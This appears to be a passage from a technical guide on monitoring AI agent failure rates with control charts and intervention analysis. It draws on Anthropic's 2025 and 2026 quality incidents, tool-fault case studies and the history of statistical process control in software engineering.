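The first error began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change caused many more to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished the rollout to all platforms by 18 September.

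The other two faults came from deployments on 25 and 26 August. The second fault was a misconfiguration that occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. The third came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

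Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

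A customer's control chart would probably have missed the first phase too. Routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. If 0.8% of the running example's 200 daily tasks were misrouted and all of them failed, the average would rise only from 16 failures a day to about 17.5. The chart takes 23 days on average to detect even a rise to 20. If 16% of tasks were misrouted for a whole day and half of those failed, the average would be about 29, and the chart would signal on more than half of such days.

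Sending one test request an hour would not have helped in the first phase either. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the chance that at least one of a day's 24 test requests would reach a wrong server was only about 18%. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where it can test each group of servers separately.

### A changed model doesn't necessarily fail more

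Log-probability tracking, B3IT and the text comparisons of Leshin and colleagues are all fingerprint tests. They compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones but don't show whether the new answers are worse. The log-probability monitor flagged one endpoint whose tokens had changed while their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. Such a change might not affect how well an agent does its work.

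Changed settings can also affect the result of a fingerprint test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. The test needs 250 requests and costs at most about five cents. The paper found that a relay that overrides the customer's settings can fail the test even if it serves the right model, and that the test alone cannot show whether the relay changed the settings or the model.

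In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared several hosts of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, stayed stable, but almost every new check of DeepInfra's endpoint registered a change. Their test compares each difference with the scatter among answers collected at about the same time, so it will keep signalling if a host's mix of machines varies from hour to hour, just as a p-chart does when the mix of tasks varies. DeepInfra's instability may therefore have been common-cause variation.

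To learn whether the agent now fails more often, the team has to measure failures, most efficiently on a fixed set of test tasks. Running the 200-task set described earlier four times before a change and four times after would usually reveal a two-percentage-point rise in the failure rate. The team must already have done the first four runs, because the old model is usually no longer available once a provider has silently replaced it.

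The fingerprint test is still useful because it gives the team a date to check. Comparing failures before and after that date is one planned comparison, not a search through every day of the month for a break, so a two-sigma difference is stronger evidence of a change than it would be on a daily chart. If failures haven't risen, the team should note the date and leave its limits alone. If failures have risen but the fingerprint hasn't changed, the model is a less likely cause, though a test of a few short prompts can miss a fault that appears only in long conversations.

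### The argument over disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on how well outsiders can follow changes to their models. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Eight of the nine had a public changelog, but these mostly covered launches and prices. Only three or four described changes in the behaviour of existing models (the paper gives both figures), and two flagged changes relevant to safety. None of the seven providers with a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

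One person did the scoring, although a second author checked the evidence. The study measures what providers publish, not how often they change a model or its serving, so a low score isn't evidence that a provider makes many silent updates.

Providers have reasons to change models without notice. They replace failed machines, install faster software and respond to newly discovered ways around their safeguards. A detailed notice about a safeguard could help people evade it. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist formal disclosure rules because these would raise costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their flexibility. Some changes may have less defensible motives, such as saving money by serving a quantised model. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers cannot verify this directly.

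Customers build products around a model's behaviour, and researchers need to repeat their experiments. A safety test also loses much of its value if the provider later changes what was tested. Outsiders cannot easily check for such changes, because six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage independent tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers should have to log any change to components such as system prompts, filters and routing within a fixed period, and re-evaluate the model after a large change in its abilities. They note that aviation and medicine already have similar rules.

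For a team with a control chart, the log is the most valuable part of the proposal. Even a bare list of dates would help, and a provider could publish one without revealing how a safeguard works. But it wouldn't establish what caused a signal. If a provider logged one change a week, a false signal would still have a 29% chance of falling on the day of a change or the day after.

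## Tracing a shift to the model, the prompt or a tool

A control chart can show roughly when an agent got worse, but not why. The provider may have changed the model, the team may have edited the prompt, a tool may have started returning different data, or customers may have sent harder work. Several of these can happen in the same week.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes the company had made to the product.

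On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But a bug made Claude Code keep clearing the reasoning at every later turn, so the model continued working, increasingly without a record of why it had chosen its approach. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer.

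The company reversed or fixed these changes on 7, 10 and 20 April. If the day of each reversal counts as free of the fault, they overlapped like this:

| Dates in 2026 | Days | Lower effort | Lost reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | 22 | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | 6 | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | 4 | No | No | Yes |

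The faults also affected different work. The lower default did not affect people who had set the effort themselves, and the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. One user might have had trouble throughout March, while another noticed nothing until the middle of April. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. It began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

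InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) says Anthropic's internal tests caught none of the three. That is slightly unfair about the first, because the tests did show slightly worse results at medium effort, and the company decided the faster answers were worth it.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in old sessions, and many staff were not using the same build as the public. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

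An outside benchmark could also miss the bug, because a task that runs from start to finish without an hour's pause would never trigger it. In *Issue*, an early April discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that MarginLab's tracker showed no problem.

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks before release and seen no loss of quality. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation, and used a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7.

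### An explanation that fitted the dates

Before Anthropic published its account, some users had already settled on another cause for the decline. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* describes a GitHub report by Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, which linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. The analysis, which Claude wrote from the logs of 6,852 sessions, was published in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The share of reasoning that was hidden passed 50% on 8 March, the same day someone independently reported the decline.

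Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in the Hacker News discussion that this change affected only the display and did not reduce the model's reasoning. He pointed to two other changes. Adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it thinks, began on 9 February, and the default effort dropped to medium in early March.

The figures in the analysis also count against hidden reasoning as the main cause. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit in early February, 2.8 between 13 February and 7 March, and 2.0 after that. Reasoning was fully visible until 5 March, so most of the fall came before any of it was hidden. The fall also began before any of the three changes in Anthropic's account. Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but a change in the work might too, and the first explanation was persuasive because it also seemed to fit the dates.

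Other parts of the comparison were unequal. In early March, the user went from running at most three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. The analysis counts 173 occasions after 8 March when a script flagged Claude for stopping early or avoiding responsibility, and none before. But the user had added each phrase the script looked for after seeing Claude use it, so the script was bound to find more in the later period.

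A record of the settings used in each run can rule out a possible cause more reliably. Cherny, posting as bcherny, checked one user's complaint against Anthropic's records and found that every request had asked for high effort, so the lower default could not explain that user's trouble. He suspected adaptive thinking because the turns in which Claude had invented facts contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching it off as a workaround. Running the same tasks with it on and off could also test his suspicion.

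### Keeping a log and splitting the chart

A team can avoid much of the guesswork in tracing a shift by keeping a dated log of every change to the model, prompt, tools, settings and grader. The log should include reversals and small edits, because nobody knows in advance which changes will matter. It should also record when each change reached customers, which can be days after an engineer approved it.

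The team should also store the version of each component with every run. During a gradual release, two versions are in service on the same day, so dates alone can't identify which one handled a particular task. The record should name the model that actually answered. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code handed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that this was visible only in the detailed logs.

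With these records, the team can split the chart by version and by type of task. Suppose a fault like the lost reasoning affects only the 10% of the running agent's tasks that resume an old conversation, and raises their failure rate from 8% to 20%. The overall failure rate rises only to 9.2%. After two weeks, that is 2.3 standard errors above the 8% baseline, if the baseline is exact. The failure rate for resumed conversations alone is 7.4 standard errors above it, even though there are only 280 of them.

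Splitting the data in many ways also produces false leads. If a team divides an unchanged agent's tasks into 20 groups, there is a 61% chance that at least one group will be more than two standard errors from its usual rate, but only about a 5% chance that one will be more than three. The team should start with the groups that a logged change could have affected. A fault in resuming conversations should not affect new conversations, so if new and resumed conversations have become worse by the same amount, the team needs another explanation.

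### Intervention analysis

Once the log has supplied a date, the team can estimate how much the failure rate changed there. The statisticians Box and Tiao developed a method for this in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975), which they applied to smog in Los Angeles and to the American consumer price index. The model is

failure rate on day *t* = *μ* + *ω* × *x*ₜ + *n*ₜ

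Here *μ* is the old average, *ω* is the size of the effect, and *n*ₜ is the ordinary variation, which may be correlated from day to day. The team chooses *x*ₜ to describe the expected shape of the effect after a change on day *T*.

| Shape | Value of *x*ₜ | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 before day *T*, then 1 | A new default setting |
| Pulse | 1 on day *T*, otherwise 0 | A one-day outage |
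| Ramp | 0 before day *T*, then 1, 2, 3 and so on | A price list that goes out of date |

Effects can also fade or build up gradually. *Time Series Regression Models*, a textbook chapter, fits a fading effect to American air traffic after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimated loss was 31% in the first month, about 20% a month later and about 2% after a year. A model that allowed only a permanent step would have given poor estimates of both the initial fall and the recovery.

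Suppose the running example fails on 8% of tasks for 28 days, and then on 11% for the 14 days after a new prompt. With 200 tasks a day, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 5,600 + 0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 2,800) = 0.69 percentage points

The rise of three points is therefore 4.3 standard errors, which is strong evidence if the days are independent. But McLeod and Vingilis (2005), in *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, warn that the usual comparison of two averages is unreliable when they are not. If neighbouring days have a correlation of *φ*, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further day, the variance of a long-run average is larger by a factor of

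(1 + *φ*) ÷ (1 − *φ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The standard error increases to 1.2 points, so the same three-point rise is only about 2.5 standard errors.

Even that may be too optimistic. The sampling noise in each day's new tasks is independent of the day before, so a correlation of 0.5 would normally mean that the underlying failure rate is changing too. The daily standard deviation would then be at least 40% larger than the binomial formula gives, and the rise would be less than two standard errors. The team should therefore estimate the variation from its own baseline. Because 28 days give only a rough estimate of the correlation, the team should also try several plausible values to see whether the conclusion holds.

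Collecting more data after the change helps only up to a point, because the baseline average is also uncertain. With a 28-day baseline and a correlation of 0.5, its standard error is 0.63 points. McLeod and Vingilis calculate that an effect has to be about 3.3 standard errors to have a 90% chance of detection, so this team could not count on detecting a step smaller than about two points, however long it waited. If the failure rate wanders without returning to a fixed average, later days add even less. In one of McLeod and Vingilis's examples of such a process, 50 observations after the change were hardly better than five.

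They also show that a test designed to detect a step can be much more likely to find one than a general test for any departure from the old pattern. Using a log to find the date of a change and infer the likely shape of its effect therefore makes the analysis more sensitive.

The method can separate overlapping changes if they start and stop on different days. Using the dates in the table of Claude Code's faults, a customer could estimate the effect of the lost reasoning twice, first by comparing 26 March–6 April with 4–25 March, then by comparing 7–9 April with 10–15 April. At 200 tasks a day, the standard errors of these estimates would be at least 0.7 and 1.4 points. But the length limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a customer who adopted both at once could not use dates to separate their effects.

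### Adding a group that did not change

Anything else that happens on the day of a change will look like part of its effect. An unchanged comparison group can reveal some of these influences. McLeod and Vingilis describe a study of whether late-night road deaths rose after Ontario's bars began closing at 2 a.m. instead of 1 a.m. in May 1996. The researchers also collected data from Michigan and New York State. If deaths had risen in all three places, the later closing time would have been a less likely cause.

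For an agent, the best comparison is the split of live traffic suggested earlier for upgrades. A reasonable substitute is a second agent with the same model and tools whose prompt has not changed. Suppose the running agent's failure rate rises from 8% to 11% after the new prompt, while the second agent's rises from 8% to 10% over the same 42 days. The new prompt then accounts for an estimated one point of the three-point rise, so most of the rise probably has another cause. The standard error of that estimate is 0.97 points even if the days are independent.

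If the second agent had stayed at 8%, the estimate would be three points, which is 3.2 times its standard error of 0.94. This is less than the earlier 4.3 because the comparison group adds its own noise. But if the correlation between days comes from something both agents share, such as an unreliable server, subtracting one agent's error rate from the other's removes much of that correlation.

Claude Code had a comparison group of this kind, because developers could also call Anthropic's models directly through its API. Anthropic says it immediately confirmed that the API was unaffected, which suggested that the problem was in the harness rather than the models. The comparison would be weaker for an outsider, since direct API users may give the models different tasks.

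### Replaying the same tasks

An experiment provides better evidence than comparing dates. The team runs a fixed set of saved tasks on the old and new versions during the same hours, so that an outage or a change at the provider affects both. If several components have changed, the team can undo one change at a time. This shows what each change does by itself but can miss a fault that appears only when two changes are combined.

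Suppose the team has replaced both the model and the prompt. It can test all four combinations, with 1,000 tasks on each:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% fail | 8% fail |
| New model | 9% fail | 14% fail |

An engineer who tested the new prompt on the old model would see no difference in the failure rate. Another who tested the new model with the old prompt would see a rise of one percentage point, which is 0.8 standard errors. Both might approve their changes, which together would raise the failure rate to 14%.

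The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one change depends on the other. Here the new prompt adds five points with the new model and none with the old one, so the interaction is

(14 − 9) − (8 − 8) = 5 points

Its standard error combines the uncertainty of all four rates:

√((0.08 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.14 × 0.86) ÷ 1,000) = 1.87 points

The interaction is therefore about 2.7 standard errors from zero. Detecting interactions reliably takes a large sample. If the true interaction were exactly five points, an experiment of this size would give a significant result at the 5% level only about three times in four.

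It makes little sense to divide the six-point rise between the model and the prompt, because the split depends on which change the team makes first. If the model changes first, it seems to add one point and the prompt five. If the prompt changes first, it seems to add nothing and the model six. The experiment does show the effect of reversing either change. Restoring the old prompt would bring the rate down to 9% and let the team keep the new model. Anthropic made a similar choice when it removed the length limit and kept Opus 4.7.

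The calculation above assumes that each combination received different tasks. Giving all four the same 1,000 tasks is better, because a difficult task then affects all four equally. If differences in task difficulty made up half of the binomial variance, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, and the same tasks were hard for all four combinations, the standard error would fall to about 1.3 points and the interaction would be 3.8 standard errors from zero.

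Pairing also shows which tasks changed. With the new model, 90 tasks fail with the old prompt and 140 with the new one. Suppose the new prompt fixes 30 of the 90 and breaks 80 others. The quick test used earlier for revised prompts gives 50 ÷ √110, or 4.8, compared with 3.5 if the prompts had been run on unrelated tasks. The team can then rerun the 80 new failures to remove those that changed by chance, and read the rest. If most of them involve long answers, a length limit is an obvious possible cause.

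### Removing prompt lines one by one

Lines within a prompt can interact too. Anthropic says its length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Removing the limit from the current prompt tested it alongside those changes, so it could reveal an effect that adding the limit to an old prompt might have missed.

A 3% drop is also easy to miss. If it means an agent's pass rate fell from 60% to 57%, a single comparison with 500 new tasks per prompt would detect it only about 16% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 4,200 tasks per prompt. Testing both prompts on the same fixed set of tasks would reduce that number, provided the set included the kind of task that the prompt line had harmed.

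Running many ablations has the opposite risk, which is false positives. Forty prompt lines and five evaluations make 200 comparisons, and about five would show a significant drop even if no line mattered. Anthropic doesn't say how many comparisons it made or how noisy the evaluation was. The drop appeared with two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing a line that limits answers to 100 words was an easy precaution. InfoQ also cites a user whose workaround for the length limit improved Claude's output, but this adds little support because the script countered five kinds of failure at once and the user had no comparison without it.

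Removing prompt lines one at a time can also miss a fault that either of two lines is enough to cause. If one line asks for short answers and another forbids explanations, the agent may recover only when the team removes both. A team that suspects such a pair should test all four combinations of keeping and removing the two lines, as it did for the model and the prompt.

Testing many prompt lines in combination can also save runs. Removing eight lines one at a time takes nine versions of the prompt, including the full one. With 1,000 tasks per version and a failure rate near 8%, the estimated effect of a line has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If the team instead spreads the 9,000 tasks over combinations of lines, arranged so that each line is present in half of the runs, every run provides evidence about every line and the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. But if the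 team tests only some of the possible combinations, it may mistake the joint effect of two lines for the effect of a third.

After these faults, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also have more staff use the public build. Changes that could make the model less capable will go out gradually, after a period of observation. A gradual release also gives the company a comparison group, as long as it chooses the early users at random.

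### When a tool has changed

A tool can change without anyone editing the agent, and the resulting failure may look like the model's fault. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents between April and June 2026 in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and could switch among eight model providers. All of them went unnoticed for a time while the automated checks showed no problem.

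In one incident, a malformed character in a web page caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake passed the error message to the next model in place of news. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu traced the failure to the input the system had given the model, though someone who read only the result would have blamed the model for inventing facts.

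Error messages can also mislead by leaving out the cause. The assistant's evening summary failed for two days with "Bad Gateway", a general message that one server has received a bad reply from another. The main provider was unavailable, and earlier jobs had used up the free allowance at the backup. The original reply gave this reason, but three pieces of software each dropped some of it before the error reached the agent. A team should therefore store each tool's original reply and version, not only the error message the agent receives.

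Stored replies let the team test a tool separately from the model. As in the earlier test of a suspected step, the team reruns the failed task several times with the reply the agent received and several times with a correct one. It can also try both replies with the old and new models, since the new model may handle a strange reply worse than the old one did. If the agent makes a call that has no stored reply, the team needs a working copy of the service.

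For live traffic, the tasks that don't need the tool are a comparison group. Suppose 30% of the agent's tasks need an address lookup, and after an update to that tool their failure rate rises from 8% to 18% while other tasks stay at 8%. The overall rate rises to 11%, as it did in the earlier example with the new prompt, but comparing the two groups points clearly to the lookup. The team should classify tasks by what the customer asked for, because the agent decides which tools to call and a change elsewhere could alter that choice.

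A replay can still fail to reproduce the fault if the test system differs from the live one. Some of Wu's incidents occurred because the developers tested on Linux while the assistant ran on a Mac, where the same commands behaved differently. Diagnostic tools can also fail. A backup failed for 60 days, partly because the operating system denied the investigators' tools access, and the tools returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Before a team rules out a component because a check found nothing, it should deliberately cause a fault and confirm that the check detects it. When Wu did this, he found 67 checks that had not been running any code.

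Wu found that the incidents came from combinations of parts that were usually simple, which is another reason to test changes in combination instead of one at a time. A person found about 70% of the incidents by reading the assistant's output. But the study left out anything that tests had caught, and it covers one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu also classified the incidents with Claude, which had helped build the system and drafted the paper. The cases show how tool faults can go unnoticed, but the percentages may not apply to other agents.

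### When nobody can identify the cause

Some shifts cannot be traced to their cause. If a team changes the model, prompt and tools for all customers on the same day, it can measure only the combined effect from live data. Replaying tasks with different combinations of the old and new versions could still separate the effects, but the team needs working copies of the old versions, including the tools and the data they used. If the provider has withdrawn the old model or changed it behind the same name, the team can no longer run the combinations that include it.

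Missing records can make a shift impossible to trace. The GitHub report's author warned on Hacker News that Claude Code deletes its session logs after 20 days by default, and most of the January logs that the analysis would have used for comparison had been lost. A team that needs a 28-day baseline and two weeks of later data should keep its records for much longer than 20 days.

The team can repair the agent without knowing the cause. It can first restore the whole earlier release on a random half of the traffic. If that half fails less often, something in the new release is responsible, and the team can reintroduce the changes one at a time, or two together where it suspects an interaction. If that half does no better, the cause is probably outside the release, for example in the provider's service or the customers' requests.

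Fixing a suspected cause also tests whether it was the cause. In Wu's backup case, somebody corrected a real mistake in the ownership of some files, but the backups kept failing, so the mistake was not the cause. If the running agent still fails on 11% of tasks two weeks after the team restores the old prompt, the prompt is an unlikely cause, even if the rise began when the prompt changed. The team should then log the cause as unknown, because naming the prompt would mislead whoever investigates the next rise.

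## What happened when software organisations charted their own work

Software companies began using control charts to track their programmers' work decades before AI agents, often because a rating scheme required it. Writing software is much less repetitive than making telephone parts, so their record is the closest thing to a test of whether the method works outside a factory.

### Five levels of maturity

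The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Defense, published the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) for software in the early 1990s. It rated an organisation on five levels according to how well it controlled its work. Its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), has much the same levels:

1. Initial: results depend on individual effort and are hard to predict.
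2. Managed: each project plans and tracks its work.
3. Defined: projects adapt a standard process that the whole organisation shares.
4. Quantitatively managed: the organisation controls its most important subprocesses statistically.
5. Optimizing: the organisation uses those measurements to keep improving.

A subprocess is one part of development, such as reviewing code. A chart of defects per project would mix requirements, design, coding and testing in every point, whereas a chart of code reviews follows one activity. According to Florence, a project had to do four things for level 4. It had to choose measures and methods of analysis, use statistics to understand the variation, monitor the chosen subprocesses and record the data. The older model worked similarly. Florence's *CMM Level 4 Quantitative Analysis and Defect Prevention With Project Examples* explains that the analysis at level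 4 fed the defect prevention required at level 5.

The 2006 version of CMMI also called for organisations to stabilise their subprocesses by finding and removing special causes. Raczynski concluded in *Is Statistical Process Control Applicable to Software Development Processes?* that no organisation could rise above level 3 without statistical process control. He wanted CMMI to let each organisation choose the statistical methods that suited it, as the general quality standard ISO 9001 did. Version 3.0, which the professional association ISACA released in 2023, partly allows this. At level 4 it calls for statistical and other quantitative techniques, so a control chart is one option among several.

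### Code inspections at Bull

In a code inspection, several programmers read a piece of code separately and then meet to agree on its defects. In *Defect Management in Development and Test*, Weller (1999) charted the inspections on two projects at the computer maker Bull. He wanted to know whether the programmers had read the code carefully enough for their results to predict how many defects remained for testing to find.

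The speeds of one project's 30 inspections seemed to fall into two groups, so Weller separated new code from changes to old code. He then charted how many lines an hour the inspectors of the new code had read while preparing. One inspection was above the upper limit, and he found that one of its three inspectors had not prepared at all. When he removed that inspection and recalculated the limits, a second inspection fell outside them. Its code contained repeated sections, which are quick to read. The remaining sixteen or so inspections stayed inside the new limits.

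The other project had 51 inspections. Apart from the last one, only one was outside the limits for preparation speed. Weller used these results to raise his estimate of the share of defects the inspectors had caught in new code and lower it for changed code. If a product starts with 1,000 defects, an error of ten percentage points in that share means 100 more or fewer defects for the testers to find. He said the initial analysis took under one to two hours a week for each project, not counting the investigations.

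Weller identified two causes using his charts and judged the work worthwhile. But he did not compare his predictions with ones made without the charts, and according to a note on one of his slides, the example data had been changed but were representative of real projects.

It helped that he charted preparation speed as well as defects, because defect counts alone often can't reveal a careless inspection. *Statistical Process Control for Software Inspections* (2001), a conference presentation on Motorola's charts, gives an example with an average of 0.1 faults per line. A module of 50 lines then has five faults on average, with a standard deviation of 2.24. The lower three-sigma limit is −1.7, so the chart would not signal if inspectors skimmed the module and found nothing. The lower limit rises above zero only when a module has more than 90 lines.

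### The Space Shuttle study

The best-known study in this field, *Statistical process control* (Florac, Carleton and Barnard, 2000), used data from the team that wrote the Space Shuttle's onboard software. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), managers throughout that programme had insisted on building in quality with software reliability methods, which depend on measurement and statistical analysis.

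Florac and colleagues used the Shuttle software data to illustrate the steps of an analysis, not to test whether control charts reduced defects. The study shows that an unusually disciplined organisation could chart its work. The Shuttle's software is famous for how few defects it had, but the team also had many other safeguards, and the study doesn't show how much the charts contributed.

### Narrower limits at Infosys

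Three-sigma limits came from factories, and software has different costs. Jalote and Saxena, in *Optimum Control Limits for Employing Statistical Process Control in Software Process*, built a model to find the cheapest limits for code reviews. For limits *k* standard deviations from the average, the cost of one cycle, from one repair to the next, is

cost = 2*hT*Φ(−*k*) + *M* ÷ *P* + *W*

The first term is the cost of false alarms. *h* is the average number of reviews before something goes wrong, *T* is the cost of a false alarm, and Φ(−*k*) is the chance that a normally distributed result falls below the lower limit. The second term is the cost of the fault until someone notices it. *M* is the extra cost of each affected review, and *P* is the chance that such a review gives a signal. *W* is the cost of the repair.

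The main example came from Infosys, an Indian software company. Its reviews covered 900 lines on average and found 9.2 defects per thousand lines, with a standard deviation of 7. Fixing a defect took 3.9 hours during the review and 4.8 hours later. A false alarm took up 3.9 hours and a repair 5.2, and managers thought something went wrong about once in ten reviews. For a fault that shifts the average by two standard deviations, *M* is 2 × 7 × 0.9 × (4.8 − 3.9), or 11.3 hours. Three-sigma limits then take up about 77 hours a cycle. Limits at 1.55 standard deviations take up about 27 hours, the least of any limits for a shift of that size.

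For Infosys as a whole, Jalote and Saxena recommended limits at 1.45 standard deviations. About one ordinary review in seven would fall outside them, so the company would have about three false alarms for every two real faults. This many false alarms is acceptable under the model because each one takes up only half a day's work.

The exact figure is not very reliable, because two of the inputs were rough estimates and nobody tried the limits in practice. The model also has a flaw when applied to these data. It treats a fault as costly because reviewers miss defects, which would lower the number they find. But the average is only 9.2, so it cannot fall by two standard deviations, or 14 defects. The recommended lower limit is also zero, so the chart could never signal a fall of any size. The broader conclusion is sounder, because cheap searches do justify narrower limits. The running agent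 gave a similar result, with 2.5-sigma limits costing less than three-sigma limits over a wide range of costs.

### The factory analogy

Binder (1997), in *Can a manufacturing quality model work for software?*, argued that the Six Sigma approach to hardware quality does not work for software. He was criticising a quality standard, though, and a process can be stable enough to chart without meeting one. Raczynski offers a reason why control charts might not transfer either. Factories mostly charted production, where they make copies of a finished design. Copying software is practically perfect, so there is nothing to chart at that stage. That leaves only the design work, which manufacturers had not traditionally charted either.

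Watts Humphrey, who led the early work on the CMM, held that Deming's ideas applied to software as well as to cars, cameras and steel. Ian Sommerville disagrees in a textbook that Raczynski quotes, arguing that software quality depends on a design process in which individual ability matters a great deal.

### Unlike tasks and unlike people

The most serious objection is that software data combine work that is too varied to chart together. In *Point/Counterpoint* (Weller, Card and colleagues, 2008), Raczynski and Bill Curtis argued that differences in skill, complexity and project conditions severely weaken control charts. Weller and David Card replied that the method is meant for key subprocesses, not development as a whole, and is useful for them under the right conditions.

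Raczynski compares the problem to a machine that makes screws from iron on some days and brass on others. A single chart for both metals has such wide limits that it misses real faults. A factory can keep two charts, but he thinks a software organisation would need so many that each would have too few points.

The figures in Jalote and Saxena can be used to check how much the mixture mattered. If defects were scattered at random through the code at a constant rate, and every Infosys review covered 900 lines, the standard deviation would be √(9.2 ÷ 0.9), or 3.2 defects per thousand lines. The actual standard deviation was 7, so nearly four-fifths of the variance came from something else, such as harder code, different reviewers or uneven review sizes. This supports Raczynski and Curtis. But Jalote and Saxena also use data from a review process in a 1999 book by Florac and Carleton, with 20.2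 defects per thousand lines and an average of 320 lines per review. Random scatter would give a standard deviation of 7.9 there, and the reported value was 7.2. If that value came from the data and not from the same formula, the process was no more variable than chance would make it. The amount of mixing can therefore vary widely between software processes, so owners have to measure it in their own.

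The shortage of data is a harder problem. The managers estimated that an Infosys review process ran undisturbed for only about ten reviews. Wheeler does not consider control limits settled until they are based on 15 to 20 values, so the process would usually have been disturbed before the chart was ready. Weller's charts worked better because a single project gave him enough inspections of one kind of code.

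Raczynski also complains that human causes are hard to find and harder to remove. An inspector may have slept badly, be going through a divorce or feel bitter about a lack of recognition, and nobody can replace these causes like a worn roller in a machine. Some human causes were easy to find, such as Bull's unprepared inspector. Most of the others are a normal part of working with people. In a large team somebody has nearly always slept badly, so poor sleep belongs to common-cause variation.

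His last complaint is about what to count. He wrote two programs with 31 statements each and the same score on a standard measure of complexity. One does simple arithmetic, while the other would take an experienced programmer some time to understand. The second offers many more chances for error, but he knew of no way to measure how many more. He concluded that nobody can properly chart defects in code.

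That conclusion goes too far, because limits based on the measured variation can allow for differences in difficulty, though they will be wider. Stephen Kan of IBM, whom Raczynski quotes, found that limits for software were often too wide to be useful, but he also helped to adapt the method. In *SPC in Software Development?*, Manlove and Kan (2006) presented examples from several phases of development at an IBM laboratory with 1,400 employees and called for more innovation in how software teams use the charts.

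### Charts kept for the appraiser

Because level 4 required statistical control, a company that wanted the rating had a reason to keep charts even if nobody used them. How often this happened is unknown, but charts could exist without affecting decisions, as at Motorola, where managers ignored the first inspection charts. *Statistical Process Control for Software Inspections* calls one common type of chart "too ugly" to use, because its limits moved up and down with the size of each module and readers could hardly make out the centre line.

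Raczynski was surprised at how many organisations analysed their inspections in great detail without knowing what share of their code they inspected. In his experience, that share was often very small. Such a company could show an appraiser a stable inspection process while releasing most of its code uninspected. He recommended tracking inspection coverage first. This is good advice for agents too, because a team that grades only the easy runs will learn little about its agent from charting them.

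### Who produced the evidence

Most of the favourable reports came from people with a stake in the result. Weller was responsible for software processes in his part of Bull, Jalote had been Infosys's vice president for quality, and Florac and Carleton worked at the institute that created the CMM. Their figures may still be right, but a company whose charts had failed would have had little reason to publish the results.

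The companies were also unusual. Weller regularly asked conference audiences whether they tracked defects, recorded where each came from and what it cost, and used the data to plan their next project. Typically only 2% or 3% did all of this. An organisation that careful probably differs from others in many ways that affect its software, so a low defect rate there could have several explanations. A fair test would have compared similar projects with and without charts, but none of these reports did so. The National Academies panel said such experiments were difficult because samples were small, variability was high and many factors were uncontrollable.

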